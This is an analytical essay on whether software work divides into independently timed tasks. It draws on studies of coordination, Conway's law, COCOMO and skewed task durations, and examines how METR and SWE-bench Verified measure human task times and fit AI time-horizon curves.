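The Lucent figures are in calendar days, so they don't measure how many extra hours people worked. In a survey of one department, developers reported about two delays a month waiting for information or a decision from their own site, and about two more waiting for other sites. The local delays lasted 0.9 days on average and the distant ones 2.4. Someone who has to wait that long usually works on something else, so a change that takes 13 days can require little more labour than one that takes 5. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a change that proves unexpectedly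 hard may end up involving more people. The model controls for the number of code submissions, but that is a poor measure of how hard they were to write.

Even so, the result is a problem for measuring tasks independently. How long a change took depended heavily on who else had to be involved, and a test that gives the same change to one person removes that source of delay. The time spent working together also varies over a project's life. Herbsleb and Mockus cite time sheets from an earlier eight-month project, in which meetings and other discussions took about half of people's time in the first month and about a tenth in the last. Tasks from the first and last months could therefore need equal hours of solitary work but quite different amounts of total staff time.

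Some of the work in a software project doesn't belong to any one component. Herbsleb and Grinter studied a project spread across multiple sites and found that integration, or combining the components, was the most difficult part. Brooks allowed a quarter of every schedule for testing the whole system once all the components were available, and only a sixth for coding. On that schedule, if a task list leaves out this testing, the project will take a third longer than the listed tasks.

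### How well the teams fit the code

If a program's modules were truly separate, a company could give each module to one team and the teams would rarely need to talk. In *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013), Cataldo and Herbsleb tested how closely two companies came to this. At one, 114 developers in eight teams built a data storage system. At the other, 380 developers in 37 teams built software for cars. Both companies made a single team responsible for each component.

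The researchers worked out which files depended on each other by counting how often developers had changed them together. They then identified pairs of developers whose files were connected, and who therefore had a reason to coordinate. Their measure, *socio-technical congruence*, is the share of those pairs who had a channel for doing so, such as being in the same team or discussing the request online. If three out of five such pairs are in the same team, the congruence between the code and the teams is 0.6.

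In both companies, developers resolved requests faster when congruence was higher, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the change, the developers' experience and other factors. Each channel had a fairly small effect, but together they mattered more than most other factors, though less than experience. Files also had fewer faults where congruence was higher. In the storage project, a file's estimated chance of a fault was 18.6% lower at the highest observed match between teams and code than at the lowest. In the car project it was 7.6% lower, over a much wider range of congruence.

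The match between teams and code got worse as both projects went on. In an average month, each developer on the storage project had a reason to coordinate with about 27 people, about 3 of whom were new since the month before. Each developer on the car project had a reason to coordinate with about 26, about 5 of whom were new. The new connections often crossed team boundaries that managers had drawn earlier to suit the components. *Development Bursts, Socio-Technical Congruence, and Delivery* criticises most research in this area for treating congruence as slow to change, and these figures support that criticism.

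This would be expected if people divide a program according to what they know at the start and later changes affect several parts at once. It also means a project can become harder to divide as it goes on. A developer might complete a task alone in the first year but need someone from another team for a similar task in the third, in which case a manager would learn little about the second task by timing the first.

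### Conway's law

Melvin Conway suggested in 1968 that organisations design systems whose structure matches how their people communicate. If Conway's law is true, how easily a program can be divided depends on who wrote it as well as what it does.

In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested this by comparing open-source programs, written mostly by large groups of scattered volunteers, with programs that do similar jobs but were written by small, close-knit teams, usually inside a company. They traced which files called functions in which others, and calculated each program's *propagation cost*, the average share of its files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files.

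| Type of program | Scattered contributors | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
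| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

In every comparison, the close-knit team's program had the higher figure, two to six times that of the other program. StarCalc had proportionally fewer direct links between files than Gnumeric, but they formed longer chains, so the number of direct links does not explain the difference. Gnumeric, the most tangled of the open-source programs, was also less of a group effort than it looked, since one person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%.

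The sample is small, with only five types of program, and the researchers did not check that the programs in each pair had the same features. They also offer two explanations that they cannot tell apart with their data. People who seldom meet may create fewer connections between their parts of a program, which is roughly Conway's idea. Or volunteers may join only projects that are already easy to divide, because a newcomer has little hope of contributing to a program in which everything affects everything else.

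Under either explanation, large open-source projects are probably easier to divide than much of the software that companies write for themselves. If so, tasks taken from open-source code would make software work in general look more separable than it is. However, propagation cost measures only what a change *could* affect. A company's developers may know from experience that most changes to a tangled program are harmless, and the study did not measure how long their work took.

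### Whether larger projects cost disproportionately more

Another approach is to ignore the parts and look at how total effort grows with size. The best-known model is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the engineer Barry Boehm fitted to 63 past projects and published in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). Its basic formula is

effort = *a* × size^*b*

with effort in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. Boehm gives *b* as 1.05 for small teams on familiar work, 1.12 for an intermediate kind of project and 1.20 for "embedded" projects, which have to work within tight constraints such as particular hardware. The corresponding values of *a* are 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6.

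If *b* were exactly 1, doubling the size would double the effort. With an exponent of 1.20, doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. An embedded program of 100,000 lines takes 3.6 × 100^1.2 ≈ 904 person-months, and one of 200,000 lines takes about 2,077. Two separate programs of 100,000 lines would take 1,809 between them, so the larger program costs an extra 269 person-months, or about 22 person-years. More generally, a project takes *k*^(*b* − 1) times as much effort as *k* separate projects that are each 1/*k* of its size:

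| Exponent *b* | Effort when size doubles | Whole project compared with 10 separate parts | Whole project compared with 100 separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | × 1.93 | × 0.89 | × 0.79 |
| 1.00 | × 2.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |
| 1.05 | × 2.07 | × 1.12 | × 1.26 |
| 1.12 | × 2.17 | × 1.32 | × 1.74 |
| 1.20 | × 2.30 | × 1.58 | × 2.51 |

Even when the exponent is close to 1, the total effort for the parts can therefore differ greatly from the effort for the whole project if the parts are small enough. The last column is risky to rely on, though, because Boehm fitted the formula to whole projects, not to tickets. In a later version, COCOMO II, the exponent ranges from 0.91 to about 1.23 depending on five features of the project, including how thoroughly the team has worked out the architecture and how well its members cooperate. A well-run project can have an exponent below 1, which means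 the model predicts less effort for it than for its parts as separate projects.

Other researchers doubt that there is a general rule. Rajiv Banker and Chris Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, analysed eight sets of project data and found support for the view that productivity rises with project size up to a point and then falls. The most productive size varied between organisations. Magne Jørgensen and Barbara Kitchenham (2012), in a paper on interpreting such regressions, note that many research studies report higher productivity in larger projects, while many practitioners believe the opposite. They argue that a statistical artefact could account for much of the disagreement.

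Suppose, for example, that effort is proportional to size, but that both also vary for many other reasons, so that their logarithms have a correlation of 0.9 and the same spread. A researcher who predicts effort from size will get an exponent of 0.9 and conclude that doubling the size multiplies the effort by only 1.87. A colleague who predicts size from effort will also get 0.9, but this implies that effort grows as size to the power 1/0.9, or 1.11, so doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.16. The two will reach opposite conclusions from the same projects about whether large projects take more effort for their size.

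Exponents between 0.9 and 1.2 are thus very hard to interpret, and almost every seriously proposed value falls in that range. Lines of code are also a doubtful measure of size, because a team that solves a problem with the same effort but half as much code looks half as productive. COCOMO illustrates how small departures from additivity compound, but the records do not establish that large projects generally need disproportionately more work.

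### Estimating a project from its parts

Managers often estimate a project "bottom-up", by listing the tasks and adding up an estimate for each. The alternative is to estimate the whole "top-down", usually by comparing it with earlier projects. Jørgensen (2004), in *Top-down and bottom-up expert estimation of software development effort*, had seven teams of professionals estimate one project each way while he recorded their discussions. Top-down estimates seemed accurate only when the team could recall a very similar completed project. He therefore advises companies to estimate bottom-up unless they have such a project to compare with.

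This is weak evidence for additivity, because there were only seven teams and a bottom-up estimate isn't a sum of isolated times. An experienced estimator adds items for meetings, integration and testing, and may allow for the effect of one task on another. If the total is close to the truth, this may be because the estimator knows that the coding tasks don't add up to the project and has corrected for it.

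Splitting a job also changes how long people think it will take. In three experiments by Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt (2008), people allotted more total time to a job when they considered its subtasks separately than when they considered it as a whole. In *If you don't want to be late, enumerate* (2004), Justin Kruger and Matt Evans prompted some participants to list a task's components before estimating it. Listing the components led to longer estimates for tasks such as holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food. For the document and the food, the longer estimates were closer to the time people took.

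These everyday tasks are not much like writing software, and the estimates may have improved only because people usually guess too low. If someone tends to overestimate small jobs, splitting a project into more of them will make the total less accurate. The experiments do show that estimates for the parts of a task don't add up to the estimate for the whole, even before anyone has started work. So when experts estimate a task's length instead of timing someone, as they have for most of the long tasks in AI benchmarks, the result can depend on whether they thought of one long job or twenty short ones.

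### Why typical times add up to too little

Adding up task times can be misleading even when each time is accurate, because most software tasks take about as long as people expect and a few take far longer. Herbsleb and Mockus describe their data as "extremely skewed", and Cataldo and Herbsleb also had to adjust for skew.

Suppose that three tasks in ten take 2 hours, four take 4 hours, two take 8 hours and one takes 40 hours because something goes badly wrong. The typical task takes 4 hours, both in the sense that this is the most common time and in the sense that it is the median, the middle value when all the times are in order. But the mean is

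0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.8 hours

A manager who plans 50 such tasks at 4 hours each will expect the project to take 200 hours, but the average project like this takes 390. About five of the 50 tasks will take far longer than planned, and those five account for more than half of the total hours. If the tasks overrun independently, the chance of finishing within 200 hours is well under 1%.

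This example satisfies separability, additivity and measurement independence. The tasks don't interact and nobody spends time on coordination. The manager's total is too low because it adds up medians. The expected total is the sum of the means, even when the tasks depend on each other. A common idealisation is that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If its standard deviation is σ, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. For σ = 1, which puts about two thirds of tasks between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median, the expected total is 65% higher than the sum of the medians. For σ = 1.5, it is about three times the sum. Adding up geometric means, which people often use to average skewed times, also underestimates the expected total.

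Real tasks seldom go wrong independently. One bad decision about how to store the data can delay dozens of them. In the extreme case, all 50 tasks in the example take equally long, so a project takes 100, 200, 400 or 2,000 hours. The median project then takes 200 hours, as the manager planned, but one in ten takes 2,000, and the mean is still 390. A company that budgeted 200 hours for each of many projects would complete most of them within budget but still exceed its total budget.

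So when a project takes longer than the sum of its task times, someone would have to check which kind of average was summed before treating the overrun as evidence that the parts interacted.

### What the records leave out

Managers try to give closely connected work to one person or one team, and they split work across sites where they think it will do the least harm. The records therefore contain mostly divisions that looked sensible at the time, and they probably understate the harm of dividing a project arbitrarily. However, comparing simple changes with cross-team changes may overstate the harm of division, since some changes cross teams because they are difficult in ways that counts of files or submissions don't capture.

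Company records also lack the isolated times. In the shop example, they would contain at best the time a developer took on task B after someone had done task A. They wouldn't include the 6 hours that B would have taken in a fresh copy of the code, because nobody had a reason to do B twice. Without the isolated times, nobody can work out how much of a project's length came from the tasks themselves, how much time the developers saved by learning, and how much they lost making the parts fit.

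Logged times also depend on what a team calls a task. On the car project, developers usually defined tasks that would take at least a week, which Cataldo and Herbsleb attribute mainly to European labour regulations. On the storage project, developers defined tasks by technical content alone, and the times varied much more. Some teams record integration as a separate ticket, some include it in the last coding ticket and some don't record it at all. The difference between a project's total time and the sum of its task times can therefore change even when the developers do the same work.

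## How benchmark designers turn software work into timed tasks

Company records lack data on how long tasks take in isolation, so benchmark designers pay people to do tasks from a fresh start and record their times. METR's procedure matters most because the time horizon depends on it, and the procedure's details determine what a label like "two hours" means.

### From an idea to a recorded length

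One task in METR's suite is to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another. The instructions don't include the conversion rules, so whoever does the task has to infer them from example files. Kwa and colleagues list the task's length as 56 minutes.

METR's designers look for work that uses economically valuable skills and that someone with a few years' experience could do. One of the study's main authors explains in a note for METR that the designers mostly write tasks AI systems can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. Because the tasks aren't a random sample of what developers do in a week, averaging results over the suite doesn't give an average for software work as a whole.

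The designer then writes the instructions, usually between a sentence and a few paragraphs long, and supplies any code, data or documents the task needs. The designer also writes a *scorer*, a program that checks the result and gives it a mark between 0 and 1. If partial credit is possible, the designer sets a pass mark. Someone has to complete the task at least once to prove that the instructions are sufficient. The need for a scorer limits what can become a task. For example, a developer might spend a week finding out what customers want, and it's hard to write a program that marks the answer. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that using a scorer makes the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for judgment.

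To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the AI systems. METR records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that timing random people would be useless because they don't do such work.

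Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out a drawback of that choice. People who know how to multiply two-digit numbers by hand need a couple of minutes to do it, and people who know how to solve a simple differential equation may need about as long, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise, and that the measure is intuitively something like the number of actions a task requires. He conceded that this is hard to define precisely.

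METR records a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed at it. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.33. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts AI performance better. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer, so adding up the recorded lengths gives too low a total.

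METR leaves failed attempts out of the calculation, mainly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. The payment scheme also made it worthwhile to give up early and move on to an easier task. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Still, the people who give up are probably those who would have taken longest, so leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, as if they were an AI system, and got about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to 8 hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of the payment incentives.

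If nobody completes a task, METR estimates its length from informal test runs and the lengths of similar tasks. Rein gives the example of finding two inputs that produce the same code under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. He thinks METR only estimated how long this task takes.

So "human time" covers several kinds of measurement. The original suite of 170 tasks had three groups:

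| Group | Tasks | What the recorded length means |
|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions: single steps, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password | 66 | The seconds a METR employee took to read the question and answer it |
| HCAST: varied tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | The geometric mean of contractors' successful attempts, including time spent reading the instructions, or an estimate |
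| RE-Bench: research engineering problems | 7 | Always 8 hours |

For RE-Bench, METR fixed the time at 8 hours instead of measuring how long people took to finish. It told people to get the best score they could and set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for 7 to 9 hours. An "8-hour task" of this kind has no natural end, so its length is the time limit METR chose.

Overhead inflates the times measured for short contractor tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Sixty 10-minute tasks of this sort would total 10 hours, of which 2.5 to 7.5 might be overhead. A developer doing sixty equally small jobs in her own project would skip most of that.

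In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks in 79 families, with typically about four human attempts at each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). A family is a set of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes, and contains 1 to 20 tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR gives tasks from large families less weight, since an AI system that can make one crossword can probably make another. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks (about 66), so it recorded an expert's estimate of their length. In the original suite, only 21 tasks (about 12%) relied on estimates.

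Changing the task suite had little effect on the results. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), most of the new estimates for 14 AI models fell within the earlier margins of error, though those margins were wide, at roughly a factor of two in each direction.

### Indivisible inside, detachable outside

METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as 1,000 one-hour tasks rather than one 1,000-hour task, because a manager could give the problems to 1,000 people and have all the answers in an hour. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

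METR wants tasks that can't be split into shorter independent ones. Otherwise a designer could make a task of any length by joining short ones together, and the time horizon would mean very little. The later hours of a task must therefore depend on the earlier ones. But each task also needs a scorer and complete instructions, so the task as a whole can't depend on a colleague's decision, an earlier ticket or any history that the instructions leave out. Kwa and colleagues accept that, as a result, their tasks usually need "much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project".

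If Scalyr, Newman's 100-person-year project, were turned into benchmark tasks, its many small, unrelated repairs would each enter the suite as a short task. The months of rethinking after the largest customer left couldn't be included, because nobody could separate them from the company. A long task has to be work whose parts depend on each other but which can start from scratch. One of the 8-hour tasks, for example, is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster without changing what it does. Some of this work is valuable, but it's a particular kind of software work.

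The suite's designers kept only tasks that stand alone, so its results can't show whether large projects divide into separate tasks. An AI system could complete every task in the suite even if hardly any software work stands alone.

The word "trivially" is also open to interpretation. If nobody has settled the date format, the shop's four pieces of work on delivery dates are all coupled, and together they might make one 20-hour task. Once the lead developer has announced her two rules, three people can work separately on three shorter tasks. The length of the tasks depends on whether the instructions include the design rules. A benchmark designer who writes instructions clear enough for an automatic scorer is likely to include some of those rules without meaning to.

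One of METR's tickets for its own code turned out to describe two separate pieces of work, so the researchers split it. One piece took a maintainer 235 minutes and the other took 5.

Under this rule, if a year-long project were a bundle of independent one-week tasks, METR would have to count it as a one-week task done about fifty times. A one-year task, in METR's sense, is a year of work that cannot be divided into independent tasks. People who compare the time horizon with the total labour in a project often have a different measure in mind.

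### Tasks taken from real projects

SWE-bench Verified, another widely used benchmark, instead takes its tasks from past changes to large open-source programs such as Django, which people use to build websites. An AI system gets the code as it stood before the change and a description of the problem, and has to make a change that passes the tests. The designers didn't have to invent the surrounding project, and the code reflects all the decisions that earlier developers made.

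The tasks still aren't a fair sample of those developers' work, because the benchmark's creators kept only problems that were well specified and that a program could check. Those criteria would exclude a discussion about whether to make a change at all, or a change whose merit becomes clear only two years later, when someone tries to build on it.

Annotators estimated task times rather than measuring them, sorting each task into one of four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, 1 to 4 hours, or over 4 hours. They were supposed to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Their estimates therefore leave out those hours, while METR's times include the time its contractors spend learning what they need.

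Kwa and colleagues had contractors try six of these tasks. Four came from the shortest range, under 15 minutes, but took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of those times was 33 minutes, whereas the researchers had used 3.9 minutes to represent the range. The other two tasks came from the 1-to-4-hour range and took between 2 and 3 hours, consistent with the annotators' estimates.

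Six tasks are very few, but the pattern makes sense. An hour spent learning the codebase makes a 5-minute repair take 13 times as long, but a 3-hour one only a third longer. The annotators' estimates are therefore proportionally too low for the shortest tasks, which lowers the time horizons of weaker models most and makes later progress look faster. Kwa and colleagues think this may be why the time horizon doubled about twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified as on their own tasks.

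### Tasks too long to time

The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and were quickly becoming too easy for AI systems. Longer tasks take many more hours of human work to time. For the original suite, METR used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Timing four people on each of twenty tasks that take a month (167 working hours) would take 13,360 hours, more than five times as much, even if every attempt succeeded. Success rates on much shorter tasks suggest that many attempts would fail.

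The forecasts depend on long tasks, for which there is less evidence. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, does not take the twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly because the suite has few very long tasks and their lengths are more often "guesstimated." The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

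Nguyen and Fithian thought it would be difficult to extend the suite beyond its longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. METR's November 2026 update extends it with tasks that have far longer estimated human times, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that AI capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

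An estimate of how long a very long task takes is a different kind of evidence from a measured time. METR's earlier method was to compare an untimed task with similar timed ones. This works well for a 40-minute task, which has plenty of timed counterparts, but a task of several weeks may have none. An expert could instead estimate each step and add up the estimates, but this assumes additivity, so a benchmark built on such lengths couldn't be evidence for it.

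Errors in the estimates would mostly cancel out across many tasks if they were random, but not if the staff consistently overestimated or underestimated long tasks. According to METR's note on the method's limits, Tom Cunningham of METR has raised the possibility that such a bias could lead the staff to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

### How much errors in the human times matter

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty from having few attempts, failed attempts and guessed task lengths. This widened the confidence intervals around the time horizons by a modest 14%.

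Systematic errors distort the time horizons more. People differ in how long they take to do the same task. If the times for every task were off by as much as this spread, all in the same direction, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a system with a measured horizon of 5 hours might actually have one of 2.2 or 11.5 hours. METR could introduce such an error just by hiring from a faster or slower group of people. It concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would beat its contractors' times.

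Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Suppose that two people finish a task in 3 and 5 hours, and two others give up after 6. METR would record the geometric mean of 3 and 5, which is 3.9 hours. But the two who gave up would have needed more than 6 hours each, so the geometric mean for all four is at least 4.8 hours. An AI system that can do the task half the time then gets credit for a longer task. Medical researchers use *survival analysis* for the same problem, when a study ends before some patients have recovered or died. Rein told AXRP that METR would need more attempts per task to use failures effectively.

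The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. We would expect this, because multiplying all the task lengths by the same number scales every AI system's time horizon equally without changing the growth rate. An error that varies with task length could change the doubling time more, and ErnestScribbler describes one that the published data can't rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger contractors, the measured lengths of those tasks would be too short compared with the easy ones. The time horizons of the latest AI systems, which depend on the hardest tasks, would then be underestimated, and real progress would have been faster than measured.

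All these checks test whether METR has the right number of hours for a skilled newcomer, not how long someone already on the project would take.

### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues compared the two directly, using tickets from one of METR's code repositories. The maintainers, who look after that code, had resolved the tickets during their normal work. The researchers then asked contractors to resolve some of the same tickets, and maintainers graded the results as if they were reviewing a colleague's code. A change scored 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 if it needed small corrections first.

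| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Difference | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| Correct a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Do the shorter half of the ticket that METR split | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| Add simple comments to 10 files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, a much larger gap than the factor of 2.3 in the reanalysis. The choice between an insider and a newcomer can therefore matter more than the differences among newcomers. If these four jobs were a small project, the contractors' isolated times would add up to almost 6 hours, compared with 35 minutes for the maintainers.

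In the notation of the shop example, the difference column roughly measures *d*, which would be about zero if measurement independence held. The measurement is rough because the contractors and maintainers were different people, and some of the contractors' trouble had nothing to do with the project. They had to look up general tools and techniques that the maintainers used every day, so a contractor who already knew the tools might have been quicker. Four jobs in one repository are also a poor sample of software work.

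The differences vary less than the ratios. They range from 64 to 93 minutes, as if unfamiliarity with the project added about 80 minutes to any task. If that held generally, a task that takes a newcomer 90 minutes would take an insider 10 minutes, while one that takes a newcomer 16 hours would still take an insider 14 hours and 40 minutes. Whose time is used would therefore matter a great deal for short tasks and very little for long ones. It would also affect the measured rate of progress. An AI system that advanced from the first task to the second would have extended its horizon about 11-fold measured by newcomers' times and 88-fold measured by insiders'. SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators estimated times for someone who already knew the code, does show the steeper trend, as expected if the pattern holds.

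But all four jobs took the maintainers 20 minutes or less, and METR has no measurement of a contractor's time on the 235-minute task. Longer jobs may need deeper knowledge. If Naur is right about what group B lacked, the extra time a newcomer needs grows with how much of the program a change has to fit. Kwa and colleagues, however, argue that an AI system that could complete month-long tasks might learn a project along the way, because new employees typically start to be useful after about a month.

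METR has a defensible reason for preferring the times of contractors new to the code over those of its maintainers, because the contractors' times better predicted how often AI models would succeed. The AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times. Based on the maintainers' times, adding comments to ten files should have been among the easiest tasks, yet the models never completed it in about 30 attempts. These models date from 2024. Newer models are far more capable, but they also start a benchmark task unfamiliar with the code.

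METR warns that an 8-hour time horizon doesn't mean an AI system can do 8 hours of an experienced professional's job. The newcomer spends some of those 8 hours working out things that a colleague already knows, such as which faults have turned up before, where to look in the code, and whether the organisation would rather have a quick patch or a thorough repair. Working these out took most of the time on the small tickets above.

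Team members also do work that METR's contractors never do. No task in the original suite involves another person or AI agent, and the environment seldom changes unless the worker changes it. The contractors never have to explain a decision, wait for an answer or discover that a colleague has changed the same file. A task's recorded length can therefore overstate the coding time and still include no time for coordination, the *c* in the shop example. Scoring the solutions also took inside knowledge. Contractors' scores for the same solutions correlated at only 50–60%, while maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91%.

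## Whether a task's human duration predicts AI success

Contractors' times predicted AI success better than maintainers' times did. But human time can stand in for difficulty only if a task that takes people twice as long is also harder for an AI system by a predictable amount. This is roughly true across METR's whole suite, where the longest tasks take thousands of times as long as the shortest, but much less true among tasks that take people about the same time.

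### The curve behind the time horizon

METR runs each AI system several times on every task and records each run as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the task's human time in minutes, *t*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β·log₂(*t*)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number β is the amount by which this falls each time the task length doubles, and α is the value for a task of one minute. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) = α/β and

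50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

For an 80% chance of success, the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is log 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 for METR's original suite. If β is 0.6 and α is 4.74, the 50% horizon is 2^7.9, or about 240 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 2^5.58, or about 48 minutes. A system that succeeds half the time on 4-hour tasks would therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found that real AI systems' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons.

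The formula comes from item response theory, which educational researchers use to estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. METR's only change was to set each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the human time, rather than infer it from the results. METR therefore assumes that all two-hour tasks are equally difficult.

Two numbers determine the whole curve, so results on short tasks affect the estimate for long ones. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

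### A long task as a chain of short ones

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain why. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation, which takes decomposition literally. Suppose that a task is a chain of steps, that one failed step ruins the whole task, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human time. The chance of success then halves over a fixed length *h*, just as a radioactive sample halves over its half-life:

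*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon is *h*. The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 times as long, or about a third instead of a fifth. An AI system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

In this model, an hour of human time carries the same risk of failure whether it is one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task and forty 1-minute ones. Difficulty therefore depends only on the total number of minutes. A system needs a 50-hour horizon to have an even chance of completing either a single 50-hour task or fifty independent one-hour tasks in a row.

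METR's curve does not have this property. To have an even chance of completing all fifty one-hour tasks, a system must succeed at each 98.6% of the time. With β = 0.6, this requires a 50% horizon of about 139 hours, while an even chance at a single 50-hour task requires a horizon of only 50 hours. If the curve is right, long tasks in METR's suite are considerably easier than chains of separate short tasks with the same total length. But the 139-hour figure depends on a part of the curve that nobody has measured well. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

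### Tests of the half-life model

Ord fitted half-life curves to METR's results for six AI systems. They fit better than METR's own curves for some systems and worse for others. Overall they fit about as well, even though each had one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio for a half-life curve is 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He called the results only suggestive and asked for a formal comparison.

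The constant-risk model fitted people much less well than AI systems. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If their risk of failure were constant, they would have succeeded only 0.4% of the time at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord mistakenly gives this figure as 6.25%, so the contrast with AI systems is even greater than he thought.

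Gus Hamilton (2026) ran a more formal test with a model that lets the risk change as a task goes on:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

Ord's model is the case where κ is 1. If κ is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls with time, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI systems and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this as evidence against a constant risk. He pointed out that if the risk falls with time, AI systems do better than his model suggests on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but worse on shorter ones.

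The three formulas give these chances of success for a system with a 4-hour horizon:

| Human time of task | METR's curve (β = 0.6) | Constant risk | Falling risk (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 71% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 25% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% | 16% |
| 40 hours | 12% | 0.1% | 3% |

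METR's curve and the falling-risk curve are almost identical up to the horizon, so results on shorter tasks are little help in choosing between them. The two also did about equally well when METR tested how well various curves predicted results left out of the fitting. But at ten times the horizon, one gives four times the chance of success that the other does, so the choice of formula matters a lot for projects, even though it matters little for the tasks METR has.

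### Why the risk might seem to fall

The simplest explanation for a κ below 1 is that agents repair their mistakes, but this makes the risk of failure fall only if repair gets easier as the work goes on, perhaps because the agent has written some tests by then. An agent that catches the same share of its errors at every stage has a longer half-life and a curve of the same shape. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs by two older models and found that GPT-4 had got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 had done so in only 2 of 32.

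The steps may also differ in difficulty. If the hard part of a task is choosing an approach and the rest is routine, an agent that has chosen well has already avoided most of the risk of failure. A long task may then be long mainly because it contains a lot of routine work.

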